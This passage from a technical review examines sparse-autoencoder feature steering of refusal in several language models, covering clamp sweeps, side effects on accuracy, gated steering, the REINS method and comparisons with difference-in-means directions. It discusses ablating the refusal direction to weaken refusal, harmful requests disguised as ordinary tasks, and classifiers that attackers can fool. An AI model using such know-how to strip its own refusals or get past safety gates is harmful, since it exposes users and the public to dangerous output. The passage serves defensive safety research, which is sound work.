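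The size of an edit only partly explains the damage it does to a model's replies. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) suppressed three features related to philosophy and self-description in Qwen3-1.7B, and compared the result with random edits that distorted the residual stream by about the same amount. Suppressing the features filled 7 of 72 replies with placeholder text, including replies to requests for recipes and car repair instructions. The random edits did so in only 6 of 2,400 replies, though they still reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third.

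A clamped feature acts on every token, including digits and answer letters where it would normally be inactive, so small disturbances can accumulate over a long answer. If a math solution has eight steps and steering lowers the chance of getting each one right from 99% to 90%, the chance of a fully correct solution falls from 92% to 43%. This would explain why raising the clamp value in Llama from 2.5 to 3.0 hurt performance on GSM8K much more than on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that needs only a one-word answer. The GSM8K score fell from 60.65% to 7.05%, while the TruthfulQA score fell by four points.

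Multiplying a feature also damaged accuracy, although it should avoid this problem because it leaves a value of zero unchanged. The team describes multiplying values before the top-k rule discards the small ones, so the edit may still have acted on many tokens. Steering only the prompts that a classifier flags as unsafe avoids most of the loss in accuracy but does not show why it occurs. Applying the same edit to the prompt alone, the reply alone or a few chosen tokens would test the cause more directly.

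**Overlap with other features.** Because decoder directions overlap, adding c times one of them also changes the component along every other direction that is not at a right angle to it:

change along dⱼ = c × (dᵢ · dⱼ)

With c = 12 and a cosine similarity of 0.1, the component along the second direction rises by 1.2. That is a small change for one feature, but the edit shifts many features at once. Features can also interact in later layers even when their directions barely overlap. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* reports that the structured effects of a feature usually span several directions in the output, so amplifying one feature can also change the probabilities of related answers.

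**The choice of layer.** The Phi-3 Mini edit was made after layer 6, so it passes through about 25 more layers, where it could disturb unrelated computations. Arad and colleagues also found that features in the first half of a network mostly track the input. Low training loss is a weak reason to prefer such an early layer. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) compared 13 Gemma Scope SAEs and found that neither sparsity nor reconstruction error consistently predicted the tradeoff between safety and usefulness. All 13 came from the same layer, though, so the comparison does not show which layer is best. The Qwen experiments used later layers but did not measure accuracy, and nobody has repeated the Phi-3 Mini experiment at another layer.

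The best-supported explanation is that the edit is too large, since accuracy depends strongly on its strength. The others are plausible but largely untested for refusal features.

### Limiting and predicting side effects

Methods have improved since Anthropic's study, mainly in how researchers choose what to steer. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, use the SAE to measure a steering vector's effects rather than to supply the vector itself. They record how steering changes the features in the text the model writes, fit a linear relationship between vectors and effects, and then construct a vector that raises the target feature while changing the others as little as possible. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* reports better steering from combining similar features.

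*Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that, with a new way of labelling features, SAE steering could match LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, in a comparison where SAEs had previously done much worse. However, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports a gap between how interpretable an SAE is and how useful it is for steering. None of these results shows that a refusal feature can be amplified strongly without making the model less accurate.

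Most studies discover side effects by steering first and testing afterwards. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, asked whether a feature's properties could predict them. The study covered 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each feature, Duan added its decoder direction once, at the last token of short Wikipedia passages, and measured two things:

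stability = average of |cos(change in output scores on one passage, mean change over all passages)|

collateral spread = number of later features that moved by more than 0.05 / size of the change in output scores

High stability means the feature shifts the output in the same direction whatever the text. Low collateral spread means this shift disturbs few other features relative to its effect on the output.

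The predictors describe how close a feature's decoder direction is to its neighbours, how often the feature is active, which features are active alongside it, and how widely its direction would affect the output vocabulary if applied directly to the output. Duan fitted a linear model and tested it on features left out of the fit. A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted and actual orderings match perfectly, and 0 means they have no relationship.

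| Model | Stability, with direction counted | Number of later features disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 |

These correlations are useful for ranking candidate features but too weak to guarantee that any one feature is safe. When Duan used the predictions to choose new features, those predicted to be clean had 26% less collateral spread in Llama than those predicted to be messy, with no significant difference in stability. In Pythia the result was the reverse. GPT-2 was the only model in which the features predicted to be clean did better on both measures, and the difference in collateral spread was not significant under the strictest statistical correction. The best single predictor also differed between models, so each new model needs its own calibration.

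Duan's edits were also much weaker than those used to strengthen refusal. Duan added one unit of the decoder direction at one position, while O'Brien and colleagues clamped a feature to 10 or 12 at every position. Duan's tests included no refusals or accuracy benchmarks. For now, the method might help researchers decide which of several refusal features to test first.

### Choosing a clamp value

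Clamp values do not carry over between models, because activations differ greatly in scale. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured an average residual stream length of about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B, each at the layer they steered. Each combination of model, layer and feature therefore needs its own sweep, starting from small values. The table shows the sweep for the better Llama feature from O'Brien and colleagues.

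| Clamp value | WildGuard, unsafe refused | WildGuard, safe refused | Balanced accuracy | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.81% | 3.07% | 78.4% | 67.95% | 68.71% | 78.85% |
| 0.5 | 63.93% | 3.92% | 80.0% | 67.56% | 69.41% | 83.32% |
| 1.0 | 67.51% | 5.40% | 81.1% | 66.84% | 69.36% | 83.93% |
| 1.5 | 72.81% | 6.88% | 83.0% | 65.56% | 68.97% | 81.43% |
| 2.0 | 76.53% | 8.47% | 84.0% | 63.38% | 67.26% | 76.57% |
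| 2.5 | 79.97% | 11.85% | 84.1% | 59.09% | 64.59% | 60.65% |
| 3.0 | 82.23% | 16.19% | 83.0% | 53.13% | 60.25% | 7.05% |
| 4.0 | 84.48% | 24.97% | 79.8% | 40.04% | 53.53% | 0.38% |

The paper's main text reports the value 2.5, but 1.5 looks like a better choice for most purposes. It achieves about two thirds of the gain in refusals seen at 2.5, and loses 2.4 points on MMLU and none on GSM8K. Between 2.0 and 2.5, balanced accuracy hardly changes while GSM8K falls by 16 points. That fall would have been hard to detect from TruthfulQA alone, so a sweep should include at least one task that needs a long answer.

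The right value also depends on how common unsafe prompts are. If they make up a share p of all prompts, a higher clamp value is worthwhile only when

p × (rise in unsafe refusals) × (value of a correct refusal) > (1 − p) × (rise in safe refusals) × (cost of an over-refusal)

If one prompt in 100 is unsafe, clamping at 1.5 would add 13 correct refusals and about 377 over-refusals over 10,000 prompts. It would be worthwhile only if a correct refusal did at least 29 times as much good as an over-refusal did harm. This ratio is 97 for the step from 2.0 to 2.5 and 190 for the step from 2.5 to 3.0, before counting any loss of accuracy. These ratios are probably too high for ordinary use, because many of WildGuard's safe prompts resemble attacks. Replacing the safe prompts with a sample of real user requests would give a better estimate.

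Researchers should also read replies at strengths along the whole curve, because amplifying a feature further can change the type of effect as well as its size. In Qwen3-1.7B, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified a feature labelled as an AI disclaimer. At high strength, the disclaimers disappeared, and a contemplative tone replaced them in some replies. Automatic checks for repetition and length missed much of the accompanying damage and detected no broken text at settings where the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. Researchers should then run a final test of the chosen strength on new prompts.

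## Steering selectively and reducing over-refusal

Clamping a feature on every prompt changes the replies to harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. In Phi-3 Mini, this raised refusals of both kinds and lowered accuracy. To make steering more selective, researchers have tried looking for a feature that changes mistaken refusals but leaves correct ones alone, and adding a gate, which is a test applied to each prompt to determine whether to steer.

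In Phi-3 Mini, multiplying a refusal feature's activation did not remove the need for a separate gate. When O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the strongest refusal feature by 100, refusal of safe XSTest prompts rose from 21.6% to 32.8%, while refusal of unsafe ones stayed at 90.5%. With a factor of 250, the model refused 55.6% of the safe prompts and 88.5% of the unsafe ones. Multiplication has no effect where a feature is inactive, so this feature is evidently active on many harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

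### Choosing a feature by its effect on over-refusal

In *Single Feature Tips the Balance*, a 2025 workshop paper, Deng, Nie and colleagues chose features by their effects instead of their activations. They added each feature's decoder direction to the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, scored the replies for harmfulness and over-refusal, and sorted the features into three types.

| Type | Effect of adding the feature | Typical subjects |
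|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | The highest harmfulness scores | Symbols, special characters, non-English text |
| Safe compliance | Low harmfulness and little over-refusal | Sentence structure |
| Refusal trigger | Much over-refusal | Politics, blame, other negative or sensitive topics |

They then steered with safe-compliance features and measured over-refusal, safety and general ability. According to the abstract, steering with a single feature reduced over-refusal without harming safety or general ability, and did better than earlier directions found without an SAE. The abstract gives no figures for the size of these effects. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, pursue the same goal by ablating a single vector.

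A feature for sentence structure probably carries little information about whether a request is harmful. Steering it could still reduce over-refusal by making refusal slightly less likely on every prompt. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Safety Representation* (2025) reports that wrongly refused prompts lie in a boundary region between harmless and harmful ones, so a small shift could change the model's reply to them.

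Suppose a model refuses whenever the component along its refusal direction is above 5. A blunt harmful request has a value of 9, while a wrongly refused harmless request and a disguised harmful one both have 6. If an edit lowers every value by 2, the model answers the harmless request and still refuses the blunt one, but it also answers the disguised one. The edit would look selective on a test set of blunt requests. A convincing test therefore needs harmful prompts that the model only just refuses. It also needs prompts that weren't used to sort the features, because the safe-compliance group consists of whichever features scored well in that sorting.

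Bhargav and Zhu (2025), in *Feature-Guided SAE Steering for Refusal-Rate Control using Contrasting Prompts*, chose features and steering strengths for Llama-3 8B by contrasting prompts from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, with prompts from an AI-generated collection associated with the OpenHermes model. They report that safety improved by 18.9% and utility by 11.1%, and conclude that well-chosen features can overcome the usual tradeoff between the two.

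These figures are hard to interpret because the abstract does not specify whether they are relative changes or percentage points. If a model refused 60% of unsafe prompts, an 18.9% improvement could bring it to 71% or 79%. A gain in utility is plausible, since weak clamping also raised Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score by about five points in O'Brien and colleagues' sweep. However, the two collections are unrelated, so the contrast may also reflect differences in topic and style.

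### Suppressing the harmful reply and adding a refusal

Amplifying refusal may not be enough if the model also has a strong tendency to give a harmful answer. *REINS* (Refusal-Enhanced Inhibitory Steering) therefore both suppresses features that support the harmful answer and adds features found in refusals.

The first edit differs for each prompt. The unsteered model begins a reply, and the method takes an opening passage of at most 32 tokens. It uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature supports that passage, giving more weight to later layers and less to features whose example texts concern refusal or formatting. It then sets the top-scoring features to zero at every token of the steered reply, which is the only reply the user sees.

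The second edit uses a fixed set of features. The team paired four instructions with four prewritten refusals, which gave 16 examples, and measured each feature's mean activation on the refusal text. They compared it with the feature's means on neutral replies and on the model's own replies to harmful prompts:

contrastᵢ = mean zᵢ on refusals − larger of (mean zᵢ on neutral replies, mean zᵢ on harmful replies)

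A feature scores highly only if it is more active in refusals than in both kinds of comparison text. Three hypothetical features show why the larger of the two comparison means matters.

| Feature | Refusals | Neutral replies | Harmful replies | Contrast score | Score with the average of the two means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 5.25 |
| Assistant style | 6 | 5.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
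| Weapons | 4 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 2 |

Subtracting the average would leave the assistant-style and weapons features with moderate scores, although neither is specific to refusals. The method adds each selected feature in proportion to its score, and only to the first eight tokens of the reply. This is much more limited than clamping a feature at every token.

The small set of prewritten refusals may favour features tied to particular wording. In one example, the opening changed from "To execute this strategy effectively" to "I cannot assist with". In Kazei's experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, a feature acted almost entirely by determining the first word, and forcing that word had about the same effect. *REINS* does not compare its method with forcing a refusal opening, so it is unclear how much the added features contribute beyond what a forced opening would achieve.

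### Results on disguised prompts

The team tested the method on GUISE, their own set of 900 harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks. The requests cover 45 scenarios, such as money laundering presented as a question about managing a crowdfunding campaign. Fictional settings account for 36.8% of the disguises. Each request has a matched safe prompt, such as a question about legitimate marketing for the campaign.

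The team also used the main model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, to refine the test set. When it gave a harmless reply to a draft prompt, another model rewrote the prompt for another try. One round of rewriting raised the share of harmful replies from 78.7% to 91.3%, so the high starting rate below is partly due to this process.

The team used 600 prompts for calibration and 300 for testing. "Other safe" covers harmless replies without an explicit refusal, and "collapse" covers empty, repetitive or otherwise unusable text. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice tests, and the last column shows how often the edited model chose a different answer from the unedited model.

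| Method | Refusal | Harmful | Collapse | Other safe | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.7% | 90.3% | 0.3% | 5.7% | 40.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Random features set to zero | 3.3% | 90.4% | 1.0% | 5.3% | 40.0% | 50.0% | 1.0% |
| Features for harmful prompts suppressed | 2.3% | 65.0% | 19.0% | 13.7% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 6.2% |
| CorrSteer | 23.7% | 43.7% | 20.3% | 12.3% | 42.0% | 46.3% | 16.6% |
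| REINS | 63.7% | 26.3% | 2.7% | 7.3% | 35.1% | 45.4% | 26.4% |
| REINS with gate | 62.7% | 26.7% | 2.3% | 8.3% | 40.0% | 49.9% | 0.1% |

REINS turned most harmful replies into coherent refusals, whereas the suppression baseline and CorrSteer often produced incoherent text instead. Two other judge models gave similar results, with harmful rates of 20% and 25% for REINS. Both of REINS's edits contributed. Suppression alone mostly produced harmless replies that were not refusals, while the refusal features alone produced refusals but left many replies harmful.

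The comparisons are weaker evidence that REINS improves on simply amplifying refusal. The paper attributes its suppression baseline to O'Brien and colleagues, but they amplified refusal features. The random control is also very weak, since only about one token in 11 would activate any of its 14 features.

REINS generalised well to three other sets of harmful requests: AdvBench, JailbreakBench and HarmBench. Without steering, the model gave harmful replies to between 49% and 57% of the prompts in each set. With REINS, the rate was below 7% on each, and more than 70% of the replies were explicit refusals.

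Steering without the gate harms the model more than the multiple-choice scores suggest. The model's score on MT-Bench, which rates open-ended conversations, fell from 7.25 to 3.15. Its success at following precise instructions, measured by IFEval, fell from 41.7% to 21.4%. Over-refusal of the matched safe prompts rose from 3.7% to 22.3%.

The main experiments also used base models, which have no chat training and so no trained refusal for steering to strengthen. They show that features for refusal text can make a base model refuse, but this reveals little about how refusal works in a chat model. The results were weaker on the one chat model tested, Gemma-3-1B-IT. Harmful replies fell from 82.0% to 51.7%, refusals rose from 3.0% to 21.3%, and collapse rose from 0.3% to 8.0%. Chat training may not explain the difference, because this model is also smaller and from another family.

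### How the REINS gate works

The optional gate is applied to the prompt before the model replies. It averages each SAE feature's activation over the prompt's tokens, then computes the cosine similarity between the result and a stored pattern. This pattern is the difference between average feature activations on harmful and harmless prompts, limited to the 256 features with the largest differences. If the similarity is above a threshold, the model is steered with REINS, and otherwise it runs unchanged. The team set the threshold to catch as many harmful calibration prompts as possible while flagging at most 10% of harmless ones.

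On the test prompts, the gate flagged 99.3% of the harmful requests and 4.3% of the matched safe ones. Over-refusal returned to 4.7%, MT-Bench to 7.22 and IFEval to 41.4%, while refusals of harmful prompts barely fell. The base model rarely refused the harmful requests, yet its activations on the prompt apparently contain enough information to recognise them.

The gate may have learned to recognise the roles and stories that disguise harmful requests, as well as the harm itself. In the paper's published examples, the safe prompts are shorter than the harmful ones, and several are plain questions without a role or story, so a gate could separate the pairs by length or style. Harmless prompts with equally elaborate stories would test this, as would disguised requests from an unrelated collection.

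### Steering after a prompt classifier

O'Brien and colleagues tried a simpler gate on Phi-3 Mini. The WildGuard classifier first classified each prompt as safe or unsafe. They then clamped the strongest refusal feature at 12 for unsafe prompts and bypassed the SAE for the rest.

| Setting | WildGuard, unsafe refused | WildGuard, safe refused | Balanced accuracy | XSTest, safe refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
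|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.33% | 6.03% | 76.2% | 21.60% | 68.80% | 82.50% |
| Steering on every prompt | 96.02% | 68.36% | 63.8% | 45.60% | 35.98% | 35.56% |
| Steering on flagged prompts | 85.90% | 9.10% | 88.4% | 22.00% | 66.19% | 84.69% |

With the gate, a setting that was otherwise too damaging to use gave the best result on Phi-3 Mini. The gate kept nearly three quarters of the gain on unsafe prompts and removed almost all of the extra over-refusal. The rise in GSM8K score is probably noise, since the model runs unmodified on math problems that the gate doesn't flag.

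These results are probably optimistic. The classifier comes from the same project as the WildGuard test set, so it may do worse on unfamiliar prompts. It also judged whether the replies were refusals, so its errors could affect both the steering and the evaluation. O'Brien and colleagues add that attackers can fool prompt classifiers, and a disguised request that the classifier misses receives no steering.

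### What a gate can gain and lose

Two error rates limit what a gate can achieve. Its miss rate, m, is the share of unsafe prompts that it fails to flag. Its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of safe prompts that it flags by mistake. Because unflagged prompts get the same replies as before:

rise in unsafe refusals ≤ 1 − m

rise in safe refusals ≤ f

These limits hold for any feature and any steering strength. If steering affects flagged and unflagged prompts equally on average, the expected rises are:

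rise in unsafe refusals = (1 − m) × U

rise in safe refusals = f × S

In Phi-3 Mini, steering every prompt raised the refusal rate by 37.7 points on unsafe prompts and 62.3 points on safe ones. With the gate, the rises were 27.6 and 3.1 points, which implies that the gate missed about 27% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged about 5% of safe ones. If an attacker raised the miss rate to 80%, the expected gain on unsafe prompts would shrink to 7.5 points, even if steering still worked as well on the prompts the gate caught.

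Dividing one rise by the other separates the gate's contribution from that of the steering:

gain / damage = (U / S) × ((1 − m) / f)

The first factor depends on the feature and the second on the gate. The table uses the Phi-3 Mini results and, for REINS, the rises in refusal on disguised and matched safe prompts. The gate factor for REINS is the combined ratio divided by the steering factor. The second row is a prediction, because nobody has tested that feature with the gate.

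| Edit | Steering factor | Gate factor | Gain per unit of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini, strongest feature | 0.6 | 15 | 9 |
| Phi-3 Mini, second-strongest feature | 1.5 | 15 | 23 |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base, REINS | 3.2 | 18 | 59 |

In all three rows, most of the selectivity comes from the gate. The last figure is very uncertain because the damage with the gate was one percentage point, or about three prompts. REINS seems more selective than the Phi-3 Mini features even without a gate, but the models and test prompts differ too much for a direct comparison.

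A gate can also change which feature is best. Without one, the second-strongest Phi-3 Mini feature had better balanced accuracy than the strongest, 79.8% against 63.8%. With the gate, the formula predicts about 83.4% for the second-strongest feature, below the 88.4% that the strongest achieved. When few safe prompts are steered, a feature's effect on unsafe prompts matters more than its selectivity.

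If the gate accounts for most of the benefit, a developer could skip steering and return a fixed refusal whenever the gate flags a prompt. Given the same error rates, this would refuse about 89% of unsafe prompts and 11% of safe ones in Phi-3 Mini. The balanced accuracy would be 89.1%, slightly better than steering, without using an SAE. For REINS, a fixed refusal would cover at least 99.3% of the disguised requests, compared with 62.7% under steering, but it could also refuse up to 8.0% of the matched safe prompts, compared with 4.7%. Neither paper reports this comparison, which is necessary to support a claim about the value of gated steering.

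O'Brien and colleagues suggest that steering could still be useful when the gate is uncertain. A fixed refusal turns every false alarm into an over-refusal, while a steered model can still answer some harmless prompts that the gate flags. SAE features could also be useful inside the gate. Yeo and colleagues found that a classifier using refusal features handled disguised prompts better than one using the full activation, but *REINS* does not make that comparison for its own gate.

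Neither gate reduces the over-refusals that the model already makes, because the gate only limits the new ones that steering adds. Phi-3 Mini refused 21.6% of safe XSTest prompts before steering and 22.0% with gated steering. Reducing the existing over-refusals would require steering the model away from refusal on prompts that the gate classifies as safe. The model would then also be less likely to refuse unsafe prompts that the gate misclassified.

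With the error rates from Phi-3 Mini, that arrangement could correct at most about 5.7% of safe WildGuard prompts and would put about 16% of unsafe ones at risk of losing a correct refusal. If one prompt in 100 is unsafe, it would correct up to about 570 over-refusals and lose up to about 16 correct refusals per 10,000 prompts. Fewer refusals would probably be lost in practice, because the model may already answer many of the disguised prompts that the gate misses.

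## Feature steering compared with the difference-in-means direction

Steering with an SAE feature takes more work than adding a difference-in-means direction, so it needs some advantage to be worth using. Most feature-steering studies don't include this comparison, so they can't establish an advantage. Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor He and colleagues used the direction as a baseline, so the accuracy losses in Phi-3 Mini could be specific to SAE features or could result from strong steering of any kind.

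### How the edits differ

Clamping a feature changes h by (c − zᵢ)dᵢ, so the change is cdᵢ on any token where the feature is inactive, whatever the prompt. Adding the refusal direction also adds the same vector, αr, everywhere. If dᵢ has length one, clamping an inactive feature at 12 and adding r with α = 12 differ only in the direction of the added vector.

Clamping several inactive features adds Σ cᵢdᵢ, which is still a single vector. A developer could compute it once, store it and steer without running the SAE. The edit that He and colleagues used on Qwen3 is a fixed vector of this kind.

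| Edit | Change to h | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Add the direction | αr | Equally on every edited token |
| Clamp a feature | (c − zᵢ)dᵢ | On every edited token, by a different amount where the feature is active |
| Multiply a feature by k | (k − 1)zᵢdᵢ | Only where the feature is active |
| Ablate a feature | −zᵢdᵢ | Only where the feature is active |
| Project out the direction | −(h·r)r | Wherever h has any component along r |

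The two ways of removing refusal differ more than the two ways of adding it. In the toy example with r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the harmful mean (4, 5, 1) has a component of 6.4 along r, and the harmless mean (1, 1, 1) has one of 1.4. Suppose a feature points exactly along r and has activation 5 on the harmful prompt and 0 on the harmless one.

| Edit | Component along r, harmful prompt | Component along r, harmless prompt |
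|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| Project out r | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate the feature | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Ablation brings the harmful prompt down to the harmless level and leaves the harmless prompt alone. Projection changes both, and pushes both below the level that is normal for harmless prompts. This is the clearest advantage a feature could have, but it doesn't require an SAE. Subtracting only the part of the component above 1.4 has the same effect:

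h′ = h − max(0, h·r − 1.4) r

A feature can also detect one pattern and write a different one, because its encoder measures h along one vector and its decoder changes h along another. A gate can do the same by combining a classifier with r.

Any gain in precision from a feature must therefore come from a better direction, from acting on fewer tokens, or from acting by different amounts on different tokens. Acting on fewer tokens is unlikely to help by itself. Joad and colleagues added feature-based directions to the prompt, the reply or both, and to every token of the reply or only every second or third one. They report that less frequent edits had to be stronger but produced essentially the same tradeoff between refusal and over-refusal. However, they skipped tokens at regular intervals regardless of content, so choosing tokens by content might still help.

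### Terms of a fair comparison

The same coefficient can produce very different amounts of steering. Joad and colleagues scale their difference-in-means direction, r, to length one, but they build their feature-based direction by averaging ten decoder directions. If those ten have length one and are at right angles to each other, their average has a length of only √(10 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.32. Adding 60 times this average would then move the activation by about 19, whereas adding 60 times r moves it by 60. Over-refusal and accuracy should instead be compared at strengths where both methods refuse the same share of harmful prompts.

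Comparing directions at one matched pair of strengths can still be misleading. In an appendix table for Gemma 2 9B, the direction for treating the model as a person and the XSTest direction both gave 95% refusal at a strength of 30, with over-refusal of 38% and 65% respectively. The first direction looks far more selective at that strength, but the XSTest direction gave 96% refusal and only 24% over-refusal at a strength of 10. Refusal was already close to its ceiling, so the extra strength mostly added over-refusals. A full curve for each method avoids this mistake because it shows each method's lowest over-refusal at a given refusal rate.

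The two edits should also act at the same layer and on the same tokens, or a difference in results may come from where the edit is made instead of from the vector. Testing on unseen prompts matters for both methods but probably more for features. Finding r means choosing among perhaps a few hundred combinations of layer and token position, while a feature search chooses among tens of thousands of features, sometimes separately for each prompt, and so is more likely to pick one that works on the search prompts only by chance.

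If the researchers keep the reconstruction error, inserting the SAE only adds computation. For Phi-3 Mini's SAE, encoding one token takes about 3,072 × 24,576 ≈ 75 million multiplications, which is small compared with running the whole model but far more than adding a stored vector. If the researchers discard the error, inserting the SAE can also change the model's output, so they need a run with the SAE inserted and nothing edited to measure that change.

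### Costs of weakening refusal

Yeo and colleagues compared the two methods as causal tests, using each to weaken refusal. They treated projecting out the direction as the upper bound on how effective feature steering can be. The table compares the side effects of this projection with those of their best feature-selection method, which uses attribution to choose among features near the refusal direction.

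| Measure | Gemma, no edit | Gemma, direction | Gemma, features | Llama, no edit | Llama, direction | Llama, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, own replies | 0.291 | 0.337 | 0.310 | 0.145 | 0.150 | 0.224 |
| Loss, the Pile | 2.852 | 2.944 | 2.891 | 1.840 | 1.869 | 1.960 |
| GSM8K | 62.2% | 59.8% | 60.1% | 83.7% | 84.4% | 84.2% |
| ARC | 73.7% | 69.4% | 72.9% | 81.7% | 81.1% | 77.6% |

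The two models give opposite results, although the team describes the losses as comparable. In Gemma 2 2B, the features raised both losses by less than half as much as the direction did, and lowered the ARC score by 0.8 points, compared with 4.3 for the direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the features raised the loss on the Pile about four times as much as the direction did, and lowered the ARC score by 4.1 points, compared with 0.6. GSM8K scores differ little between the methods in either model.

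Yeo and colleagues suggest that Llama is more sensitive to interventions because it is larger. This doesn't fit the results for the difference-in-means direction, which did less damage in Llama than in Gemma on all four measures. The features or the dictionary are a more likely cause. The features were supposed to be nearly inactive on harmless prompts, so a large rise in loss on ordinary text suggests that some of the Llama features are active on that text and have functions other than refusal.

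The SAE's reconstruction error probably didn't cause the side effects in Gemma. Inserting the reconstruction at a single layer raised the loss on Gemma's replies by at least 0.125, while editing the features raised it by only 0.019, so the team evidently kept the error term when it edited the features.

The comparison is uneven in other ways:

- The team projected the direction out at every layer but edited features only at selected layers.
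- They did not match the two edits by effect. If the features weakened refusal less than the direction, lower costs in Gemma are partly what one would expect from a weaker edit.
- They selected features separately for each harmful prompt when they measured harmful replies. A math problem has no features selected for it in this way, so the side effects apparently come from shared sets for whole collections of prompts. The measured benefit and the measured cost then belong to different edits.

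The team tested five strengths of the feature edit in Gemma. As the strength increased, harmful replies rose from 29% to 75% and then fell to 70%, while ARC accuracy fell from 73% to 69%. At the strongest setting, ARC accuracy was about the same as with the direction. The strength used in the main comparison gave harmful replies to 68% of prompts with no loss on ARC relative to the weakest edit. Part of the features' advantage on ARC may come from the choice of a moderate strength. Projection has no coefficient to vary, so a matching curve for the direction would need partial projection, which removes only a fraction of the component along r.

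### Raising refusal in Gemma

Joad and colleagues provide the most direct comparison for edits that strengthen refusal. Because their feature-based edit adds a fixed vector, the experiment tests whether the SAE supplies a better direction, but not whether editing only where a feature is active would help.

The team tested all eleven kinds of refusal on 200 prompts, on which the unedited model scores 50% for both refusal and over-refusal. The table shows six of these at the highest strength reported for each method in Gemma 2 9B. "Indeterminate requests" are too ambiguous to have a definite answer.

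| Source of the direction or features | Direction, harmful refused | Direction, harmless refused | Features, harmful refused | Features, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hate speech | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Professional advice | 100% | 100% | 97% | 86% |
| Indeterminate requests | 96% | 93% | 96% | 84% |
| Incomplete requests | 92% | 94% | 89% | 81% |
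| Unsupported requests | 98% | 97% | 71% | 65% |

Both methods made Gemma refuse nearly every request, harmful or not. Averaged over all eleven kinds, the gap between refusal and over-refusal was 0.3 percentage points for the directions and 4.6 for the features. The features look slightly more selective, but some of that difference may reflect weaker steering, since they raised refusal to 95.2% on average, compared with 98.5% for the directions.

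The result for indeterminate requests avoids this problem because both methods refused 96% of harmful prompts. The features refused 84% of harmless prompts (a gap of 12 points), and the direction refused 93% (a gap of 3). Taken at face value, the features produced nine fewer over-refusals per 100 harmless prompts than the direction did.

Nine prompts is a small difference for a test of this size. If the two results came from separate samples of 100 prompts, the standard error of the difference would be

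√((0.84 × 0.16 + 0.93 × 0.07) / 100) ≈ 0.045

or 4.5 percentage points. A difference of two standard errors would be moderately strong evidence if the researchers had planned only this comparison, but here it is the largest gap among eleven. Using the same prompts for both methods could make the comparison more precise, but the paper's own figures are less stable than that. An appendix lists the same direction at the same strength with 99% refusal and 90% over-refusal. The gap is then 9 points, only 3 less than for the features.

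The judge adds more uncertainty. Joad and colleagues compared the WildGuard classifier with three human annotators on replies to XSTest. WildGuard agreed with the majority label on 89.5% of all replies, and on 96.3% of those where the annotators were unanimous. It classified some clarifying questions as refusals when the annotators were divided. Edits derived from ambiguous requests tend to produce replies about missing context or inability, so a small change in wording could change how WildGuard classifies several of them.

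### What the strongest settings hide

When both rates are close to 100%, the gap between them must be small. The appendices also give results for weaker edits. The table averages these results over the eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma.

| Edit | Strength | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 10 | 94.2% | 23.5% | 71 |
| Direction | 30 | 96.2% | 55.2% | 41 |
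| Direction | 60 | 98.7% | 85.7% | 13 |
| Direction | 100 | 99.6% | 97.2% | 2 |
| Features | 10 | 61.9% | 48.6% | 13 |
| Features | 30 | 75.5% | 59.8% | 16 |
| Features | 60 | 95.2% | 90.5% | 5 |

Saturation hides differences. When the steering strength rose from 30 to 60, the features' average gap fell by about two-thirds. The gap for features related to inappropriate topics fell from 28 points to 5, and the gap for the difference-in-means direction fell from 71 points to 2.

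The table also seems to reverse the earlier result. For indeterminate requests, the direction gave 96% refusal and 40% over-refusal at a strength of 30, a gap of 56 points. The features had a gap of 12 points at the same refusal rate. If both gaps came from the same test, the direction would be far more selective.

The feature and direction results probably don't start from the same baseline. The paper puts the unedited model at 50% on both measures, and the feature results start near there. With the direction at its weakest, over-refusal was already down to 23.5% and refusal up to 94.2%. A weak push towards refusal is very unlikely to correct half of a model's mistaken refusals while also fixing most of the missed ones. The paper describes both rates as rising from 50%, which contradicts the table. The direction results may come from a different set of prompts, on which Gemma already did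 well.

Each curve still tells us about its own method, and both show that the main tables use too much steering. Joad and colleagues say they chose the smallest strength that gives at least 90% refusal with acceptable over-refusal. According to their appendix, ten of the eleven directions reached at least 90% refusal at a strength of 10, yet the main table uses 100. Their claim that all refusal directions produce nearly the same tradeoff therefore relies heavily on a setting where no other result was possible. The two curves can't settle which method is better, because they don't seem to share a starting point. Running both methods on the same prompts, at strengths that bring refusal to perhaps 70%, 80% and 90%, would settle it.

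### The Llama results

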